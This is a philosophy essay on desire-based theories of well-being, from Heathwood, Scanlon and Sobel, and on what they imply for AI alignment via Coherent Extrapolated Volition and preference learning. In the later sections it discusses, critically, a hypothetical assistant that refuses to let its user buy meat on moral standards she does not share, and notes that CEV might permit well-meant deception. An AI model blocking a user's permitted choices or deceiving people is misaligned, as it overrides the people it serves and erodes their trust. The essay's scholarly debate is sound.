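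Satisfying some actual desires still seems to do a person no good. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he sees, for no further reason. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes a mere disposition to pursue something from genuine attraction to it, and counts only attraction. Satisfying the man's urge does not benefit him, because having the radios on does not appeal to him. Parfit's addict also does not benefit from his daily dose if he is not attracted to it.

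The distinction also explains how people can act against their own interests while doing what they most want to do. In one of Heathwood's examples, you give a friend the last slice of pizza because it is the selfless thing to do, though you badly want to eat it yourself. You want to give it away in the sense that you choose to, but you are attracted to the idea of eating it. In another, a man who is giving up smoking has a miserable month resisting his cravings, even though he does what he has chosen to do every day.

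This brings Heathwood closer to Scanlon in one respect. In *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon argued that a bare urge to act is not what we ordinarily mean by a desire, and that when we desire something, our attention keeps returning to considerations that seem to count in its favour. Attraction in Heathwood's sense involves enthusiasm, but need not involve the thought that anything counts in favour of its object. So Heathwood has to accept that counting grass is good for a man who is genuinely attracted to it, and that torturing kittens can be good for someone drawn to it. Defenders of this position add that we can still criticize such desires on moral or aesthetic grounds.

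A more serious problem concerns people whose desires have adapted to what they can get. The women in Nussbaum and Sen's example express no desire for literacy. On an actual-desire theory, learning to read would benefit them only if it helped satisfy other desires, now or later. If they have given up wanting everything that reading might bring, the theory may imply that they are missing very little. Heathwood says the theory may be unable to meet this objection.

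Defenders of actual-desire theories also disagree about desires for remote things, such as the recovery of Parfit's stranger. Lukas, in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, defends a theory that counts every desire, so the recovery benefits me even if I never hear of it. Heathwood has suggested that a satisfied desire benefits a person only if she is aware that it is satisfied. This implies that a husband's affair does not harm his wife if she never finds out and it has no other effect on her. Barrett, in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, points out that I can want my child to win an award for my child's sake or for my own. If only desires for my own sake count, the stranger's recovery does not benefit me. But it may be difficult to explain wanting something for my own sake without relying on an idea of what is good for me.

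### Reasons of taste

Matters of taste are the most promising cases for desire theories. When one person has more reason to choose chocolate ice cream and another to choose strawberry, the obvious explanation is that they like different things. Scanlon said that the reason in such cases is enjoyment. Sobel (2005), in *Pain for Objectivists*, asks what enjoyment is. If an experience is enjoyable because the person wants it for the way it feels, desire is part of what gives her the reason. If enjoyment is a particular kind of feeling, like pins and needles, someone might have the feeling and dislike it. Sobel cannot see what mistake that person would be making, or why she would have a reason to seek the feeling.

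Scanlon replied in 2002 that an experience is probably pleasant only if the person wants it while she is having it. But he denied that the reason for having it is that it satisfies a desire. Wanting an experience beforehand does not make it pleasant, so he concluded that desire matters because of its effect on the experience itself. On his view, we have reason to bring about a whole that includes both the sensation and the desire for it.

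Sobel took this to mean that liking a sensation changes how it feels, and that the changed feeling provides the reason. He then asked whether a person must also like the changed feeling to have a reason to seek it. If she must, two people could have exactly the same feeling and only one would have a reason to seek it, so the feeling alone cannot provide the reason. If she need not, she could have a reason to seek a feeling she dislikes.

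This is a strong objection to the view Sobel describes, but Scanlon can reply that the whole includes the desire itself, not just its effect on how the sensation feels. Two people who have the same sensation are then in different states if only one of them likes it. Scanlon must then admit that desires are often part of what gives us reasons, but not that satisfying desires is good in general, because on this view desire matters here as part of enjoyment. Fletcher's example of an ascetic shows the difference. The ascetic may experience a pleasure that consists partly in wanting a sensation, while wishing he were not having any pleasure. Someone who thinks pleasure is good can say that this pleasure is good for him despite that wish.

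Scanlon's exception for trivial cases would not be enough without this admission. Sobel notes that Scanlon applied the exception to acting on a whim, which he contrasted with enjoyment, an important source of reasons in his view. Severe pain is not trivial in the way a choice between flavours may be, so if pain is bad partly because of how much we want it to stop, desire contributes to some of our most serious reasons.

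Sobel also suggests why present desires might have special authority, as the roller-coaster example seemed to require. A person who is having an experience knows better than anyone what it is like, so her reaction to it is especially well informed. A fifteen-year-old can learn a lot about roller-coasters, but he cannot know how a ride will feel when he is fifty. This explanation works well for experiences but is less convincing for a career or a political cause, where how things feel at the time is not the main concern.

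### What still divides the two sides

One remaining disagreement is whether we can describe idealization without making value judgements. Sobel's ice-cream test shows that we can when people choose between experiences and can be given an accurate impression of each. When they choose between whole lives, someone with accurate information may still crave the limelight or want to count blades of grass. A desire theorist can then accept the result, as Heathwood does, or add a further requirement. Griffin's requirement of appreciation excludes such desires only by bringing in a value judgement. Harsanyi's requirement that preferences be genuine comes closer to avoiding one, but it does not exclude every grass-counter.

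The other disagreement is over whether desire alone ever gives us a nontrivial reason. Enjoyment does not settle this, because it involves an experience as well as a desire. A better case is a fan who has longed for years for her team to win a championship. Its victory may be worth no more in itself than its opponents' would be, and Harsanyi points out that we are pleased when our team wins because we already wanted it to. Heathwood thinks the victory is clearly good for such a fan. But suppose she is unconscious during the final and dies without learning the result. On Lukas's theory, the victory still makes her life better. If Heathwood is right that she must be aware of it to benefit, her desire and its satisfaction are not enough, and her benefit looks much like enjoyment of the win. Heathwood could accept that and say that enjoying the win is itself a way of wanting it. Scanlon could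 accept this too, without agreeing that the wanting makes it good.

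## What the argument means for AI aimed at extrapolated preferences

Informed-desire theories have a counterpart in AI research. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) considers what a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, should do if someone managed to build one that reliably pursued a chosen goal. He answers that it should do what humanity would want, so far as people's wishes agree, if they knew more and thought better. To "extrapolate" someone, in his sense, is to work out what she would want after these improvements.

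Yudkowsky does not mention Scanlon, and coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) covers more than well-being, since people also have wishes about justice, animals and the distant future. But the difference between what makes something good and what is evidence that it is good applies to those wishes too. Scanlon's argument affects CEV differently depending on whether one takes it as a definition of what is good, a way of finding out what is good, or a fair way for people who disagree to share power over the future.

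### What CEV asks for

Yudkowsky explained his definition of CEV clause by clause. To illustrate "knew more", he imagined Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would not help him. "Thought faster" also covers thinking better. For example, someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a much simpler method after another week's thought. Both clauses sound factual, and they match the information and careful reasoning that Harsanyi required.

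The next clause, "were more the people we wished we were", sounds evaluative, but it relies on each person's own ideals rather than the programmers', and an AI could in principle discover those ideals by studying the person's mind. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. An AI that modelled Fred with less hatred would find that he was horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky did not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. But the same clause could also remove compassion. A slaughterhouse worker who is ashamed of pitying the animals, and wishes he were tougher, would lose his pity when the AI extrapolated him.

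The clause "had grown up farther together" requires the AI to model how people influence one another, because nobody forms opinions in isolation. Choosing which influences to include is partly a value judgement, since Yudkowsky wanted to include the social forces that make people nicer and expected CEV to ignore some others. Two further clauses govern when the AI acts. Where it cannot predict what people would come to want, it leaves their options open. Where their wishes conflict, it considers how strong and how consistent they are, so a strong wish of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused wish of 60 per cent. Any rule for weighing people's wishes involves a judgement about fairness, even if it looks technical.

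Finally, the AI should work with wishes "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated, interpreted as we wish that interpreted". People's wishes therefore determine which of their desires count and whether to replace the procedure itself. Yudkowsky meant CEV only as a starting point, from which humanity could choose something better.

### Extrapolation as a definition of what is right

Arbital, a website about AI alignment and other subjects, has an article called *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* that turns extrapolation into a moral theory. According to the theory, a person who asks what is right is asking what she would want if she knew more, had considered more arguments and understood herself better. The article names Rawls, Harsanyi and Railton among the theory's closest antecedents, but not Scanlon.

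In one of its examples, a trustworthy AI tells you that you would not want to eat cows if you thought about it for a while. You would then have learned something about whether eating cows is right. Scanlon could agree, but on his argument the cows' suffering, or the value of their lives, would be what made eating them wrong, and your extrapolated wish would only be evidence of it.

The article defends the theory by comparing rightness with counting. A pill that changes how many apples you think are on a table does not change the number of apples. Similarly, a pill that made you want to murder people would not make murder right, because what is right for you depends on extrapolating the mind you actually have. This answers the crude objection that anything would be right if someone could make us want it. But double-counting apples is a mistake because the result does not match the number on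 the table. If the cows' suffering makes judgments about what is right correct or mistaken in the same way, extrapolation is a way of finding out what is right, and Scanlon's point stands. If nothing does, the theory faces Enoch's question of why people's wishes should need correcting at all.

Yudkowsky's 2004 text does not commit him to this theory. He did write that he would take the reply he would give if he knew more and thought faster and "call it the right answer". But he also wrote that CEV has "no moral authority", and that he would refuse to help people get certain things even if their extrapolated wishes agreed on them. He could not consistently say this if he thought humanity's agreement made things good.

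### Extrapolation as evidence

In 2013, Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author writing as crazy88 compared CEV with theories on which something is good for a person if a fully informed version of her would advise her to pursue it. Those theories try to define value, but Muehlhauser and crazy88 think CEV, applied to one person, has the more modest aim of helping an AI learn, with reasonable accuracy, what is valuable to her. This is close to the role Scanlon gave informed desires, although Muehlhauser and crazy88 take their objections from Sobel and do not mention Scanlon.

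Sobel argued in 1994 that a person has no single informed self to consult, because her outlook changes over time and her informed selves at different ages might give conflicting advice. Muehlhauser and crazy88 suggest that an AI could model many versions of her, starting from different ages and developing along different paths, and let some of them vote and trade with one another as a parliament. They accept that this might not be an adequate definition of value, but say they would feel better informed about what they value if they knew what their own parliaments had decided.

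That may be true, but what a person values is not always good for her. A parliament made up of versions of the man who craves the limelight might accurately report that he values it, even if it is not good for him. Consulting many versions of a person also reduces error only if most are fairly reliable and they do not all share the same faults.

Sobel's last objection raises the same problem. An informed self who has experienced a nearly perfect existence might conclude that the ordinary person would be better off dead. Muehlhauser and crazy88 admit that a parliament may not prevent this. They call this a worry about bias, but if informed wishes determine what is good for a person, it is hard to see what the informed self could be biased about. We suspect bias because we already believe that ordinary lives are worth living.

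Before using CEV as evidence, then, we would have to test it on questions we can already answer. It does well in the cases of Fred's diamond and a person who reaches for a glass of bleach thinking it is water. But both people, like Harsanyi's pneumonia patient, are mistaken only about how to get what they want. Success in such cases gives us some reason to trust CEV, but much less reason to trust it about what to want in the first place.

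Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the AI. But as Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* points out, if the ancient Greeks had looked ahead at the result of their own CEV, they might have been horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle. Their horror could have meant either that CEV had gone wrong or that they had been wrong to value glory. To tell which, they would have needed to know why their extrapolated selves had stopped caring about it.

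Yet Yudkowsky thought CEV would harm people by displaying its reasoning, because they ought to work out their own philosophies. If CEV is evidence, hiding its reasoning withholds the most useful part, since we can judge the reasons behind a wish for ourselves once we know them. Yudkowsky was cautious about wishes with no reasons that anyone now could understand. He thought that if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, this might not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying it. Scanlon could accept this, since even weak evidence can be a good reason to avoid a step we might regret.

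### The same person, extrapolated twice

The condition "knew more" doesn't specify how a person learns the facts, and this can change what she wants. In an invented example, Maria eats meat and has never thought much about where it comes from. An AI models two versions of her, and both learn the same facts about slaughterhouses, including how workers stun the animals, how often this fails, and what biologists know about pain in pigs and cattle. One version learns these facts by standing close to the animals and watching them die, and she comes to want the slaughterhouses closed. The other learns them by working on the line for ten years. By the end she still knows the facts, but she hardly notices the animals and sees nothing that needs to change.

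The condition "knew more" gives no reason to prefer either of them. Neither does "thought faster", because both may reason perfectly well from the facts and from what they care about. Brandt's test combines vividness with repetition, which lead to different answers here.

The second Maria has seen far more of the animals' suffering than the first, so it is hard to argue that she is calm because she has lost touch with the facts. A medical student may faint at her first operation while a surgeon who has performed thousands stays calm, but few people would say that the student sees more clearly what surgery is like. We trust the surgeon's calm because we think operations are worth the blood, but we distrust the second Maria's because we suspect that the animals' suffering matters and that she has stopped noticing it. Someone who thought the suffering did not matter would say that the first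 Maria is like the student. This disagreement is about what the facts give us reason to do, so learning more about slaughterhouses may not settle it.

CEV could take no side, since it leaves options open where it is unclear what people would want. But it still needs a rule for which versions of Maria to consider. If it considered every version that some series of experiences could produce, including brainwashed ones, they would agree on almost nothing. The Arbital article on moral theory excludes influences that merely change our minds, such as a moving pattern that hacks the brain, and it draws the line using conditions we would endorse. That rules out the pattern, but habituation is harder to classify because it is part of how most people form their settled views.

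Philosophers have noticed a similar problem outside discussions of AI. Reasons often fail to single out one choice. Horne (2022) argues in *Too many cooks* that this is a problem for theories that base value on idealized attitudes, although some philosophers have thought it a problem only for those who believe in objective values.

If every plausible way of extrapolating people's preferences leads to the same wish, nobody has to choose between them. They would probably agree on avoiding disasters such as an AI killing everyone, and perhaps on avoiding most of the severe losses on Scanlon's list. Yudkowsky pointed out that people often disagree because of factual mistakes, poor reasoning or impulses they would rather not have. He also thought that hatreds tend to cancel each other out while goodwill adds up. Others expect less agreement. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats CEV as a forerunner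 of its own approach but does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint, and *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that humanity has a hidden goal it needs AI to discover.

### Wishes about how to extrapolate

Yudkowsky would let Maria's own wishes decide how the AI extrapolates her. The present Maria may not want to look away from what she eats, which favours the first version. But that is an actual desire, and it can have the same faults as her other actual desires. She might feel this way only because she read a moving article that morning. Or she might prefer gradual habituation because she suspects that close attention would put her off bacon, and she wants to go on eating it. It is also unclear why a wish about her wishes should have more authority than her wish for bacon.

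We could instead ask what Maria would prefer if she were better informed. But then we have to choose which informed version of her to ask, and each may recommend the experiences that shaped her. The first Maria is grateful that somebody made her look, but the second considers her squeamish.

Yudkowsky saw that it would be circular to find out what "wiser" means by asking what we would mean by it if we were wiser. He thought we could instead begin with people as they are, give them more knowledge and faster thought, ask them what wisdom is, and use their answer in the next round. In symbols, the programmers choose a procedure E₀ and apply it to the actual person P₀, which produces P₁. P₁ then chooses a procedure E₁, and applying E₁ to P₁ produces P₂. This continues until neither the person nor the procedure changes.

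Each round uses only the results of earlier ones, so the process isn't circular. But it may never settle, and where it settles can depend on E₀. If Maria learns through close exposure to the animals in E₀, she may keep choosing close exposure in every later round, and the same goes for habituation. Yudkowsky accepted that different starting procedures might lead to different stable results, each best by its own standard. He did not mind, "As long as we end up in a Nice Place to Live." That is a reasonable hope, but it requires a way of judging places to live that doesn't depend on which procedure the programmers happened to start with.

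So the clause still requires the value judgement. Part of it depends on people's actual wishes about their own wishes, and the rest is left to the programmers who choose E₀. Yudkowsky acknowledged the programmers' part, writing that "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." A desire theorist can reply that extrapolation has to start from some actual desires. But if informed desires get their authority from actual ones, it is no longer obvious why the informed desires should override the actual ones.

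### Fairness and authority

Much of Yudkowsky's case for CEV is about fairness. He thought that whoever happened to program the first superintelligence deserved no more say than anyone else, and he called CEV "my attempt not to be a jerk". He asked what advice he would give to terrorists who were building a superintelligence and honestly wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. He would advise them not to program in their own moral principles, and he concluded that he should follow the same advice. People who disagree about ethics might accept CEV for this reason, without agreeing on what outcome it would produce.

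Scanlon's argument is no objection to this. In *Who's to decide what makes a life better?*, Scanlon (2011) distinguishes two kinds of authority. The US Supreme Court can settle what the law is, because its decision makes it so, but nobody can settle what makes a life good in this way, even for herself. Each person does have authority, within limits, over how she lives, so others should often leave her alone even when she chooses badly. CEV could likewise give people a say over the future they will live in without implying that their wishes make that future good.

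However, Scanlon was writing about decisions people actually make. Maria has a claim to have others respect her choice of dinner, but it is much less clear that she has a claim to have them respect what a better-informed Maria would choose, especially if the real Maria objects. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) gives the example of a personal AI assistant that refuses to let its user buy meat because of moral standards she does not share. The article argues that if this is coercion, the people who set the standards are mainly responsible. Telling the user that she would share those standards after enough time in a slaughterhouse doesn't seem to remove her complaint.

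Yudkowsky agreed about relations between human beings, writing that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". But Yudkowsky made an exception for a superintelligence because of its power. A genie has not helped Fred if it warns him that his wish is deadly and then grants it when he insists. This is a good reason for an AI to prevent disasters, but a weaker one for changing what Maria eats. Yudkowsky guessed that people would want CEV to give humanity emergency first aid and leave the rest to them.

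People's authority over their own lives also doesn't settle who should have a say about the lives of others. The Arbital article on CEV proposes extrapolating the preferences of all living humans, partly because they are an obvious group to agree on and are the ones who could protest. It leaves out animals and the dead. A commenter objected that people could argue just as well for including every human who has ever lived, or for giving the rich more weight because they already have more influence. The article predicts that a minority who care strongly about animals would protect them, since most other people would gain little from hurting them. If that turned out to be wrong, animals would have no say with which to protect themselves.

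The article also describes a hypothetical majority whose extrapolated wishes would allow them to keep artificial people as slaves. It suggests extrapolating the wishes of the project's contributors separately and letting them veto a result that is "in some non-relative sense too horrible to be allowed". This resembles Scanlon's view that a society may refuse to count preferences that come from hatred. The veto is still a vote, but the contributors would have to judge what would happen to the victims as well as say what they want.

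### Models that include people's reasons

A more common approach than CEV is to train an AI on the choices people make between possible responses. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain that such methods often assume people are more likely to choose better options. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(βU), where U is its expected utility and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. Given two options with utilities of 1 and 0, a person with a β of 1 would pick the better one about 73 per cent of the time.

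This treats mistakes as random, but people also make systematic ones, and their behaviour alone does not show which choices are mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann, who found that even favouring simple explanations cannot rule out the absurd theory that people consistently act against their own preferences. CEV has this problem too, because an AI has to separate what Maria wants from her errors before it can correct the errors.

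Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that a ranking of options leaves out the reasons and values from which people form their preferences. This is close to Scanlon's claim that desires respond to features of their objects. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that AI systems should follow standards suited to their roles, such as being a good assistant, and that the people affected should agree on those standards.

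In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) come closer still to Scanlon's objection to informed-desire theories. They discuss attempts by economists and others to correct preferences, for example by excluding choices made under addiction, and ask what counts as "full information". A person's preferences do not determine the answer, so it has to come from judgements about human flourishing. The researchers reach this point through welfare economics. Elsewhere they mention the central idea of *What We Owe to Each Other*, that norms need reasons nobody could reasonably reject, but this is a test for rules between people, not an account of well-being.

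Edelman and colleagues would have AI systems represent what people pay attention to when they choose, and count a new value as an improvement if it corrects an error or omission in an old one. For Maria, this would mean noting that one version of her attends to the animals and the other to the speed of the line, and asking whether the second has left something out. That is a better question than which version knows more. But to conclude that the second has left something out, we have to judge that the animals' suffering deserves attention. Edelman and colleagues hope to avoid imposing any particular vision of a good life, but it is hard to see how they could stay neutral in a case like this.

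*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) criticizes CEV as "volitional all the way down", because even a well-meant deception would be acceptable if humanity's extrapolated wishes favoured it. The paper argues that AI systems should always be accurate, honest, competent and law-abiding because almost any set of goals depends on these things. This rule would prevent the deception, but it would not help with Maria, since an AI could teach her the facts in either way while being honest and accurate.

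Another possibility is to aim AI directly at people's well-being. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) considers this and observes that disagreement about what well-being consists of is relatively narrow. An AI that relied on a list of goods would use the kind of theory Scanlon favoured. Even if it knew exactly what would make Maria's life better, that would give it a reason to tell her and offer help, but no authority to decide how she lives.
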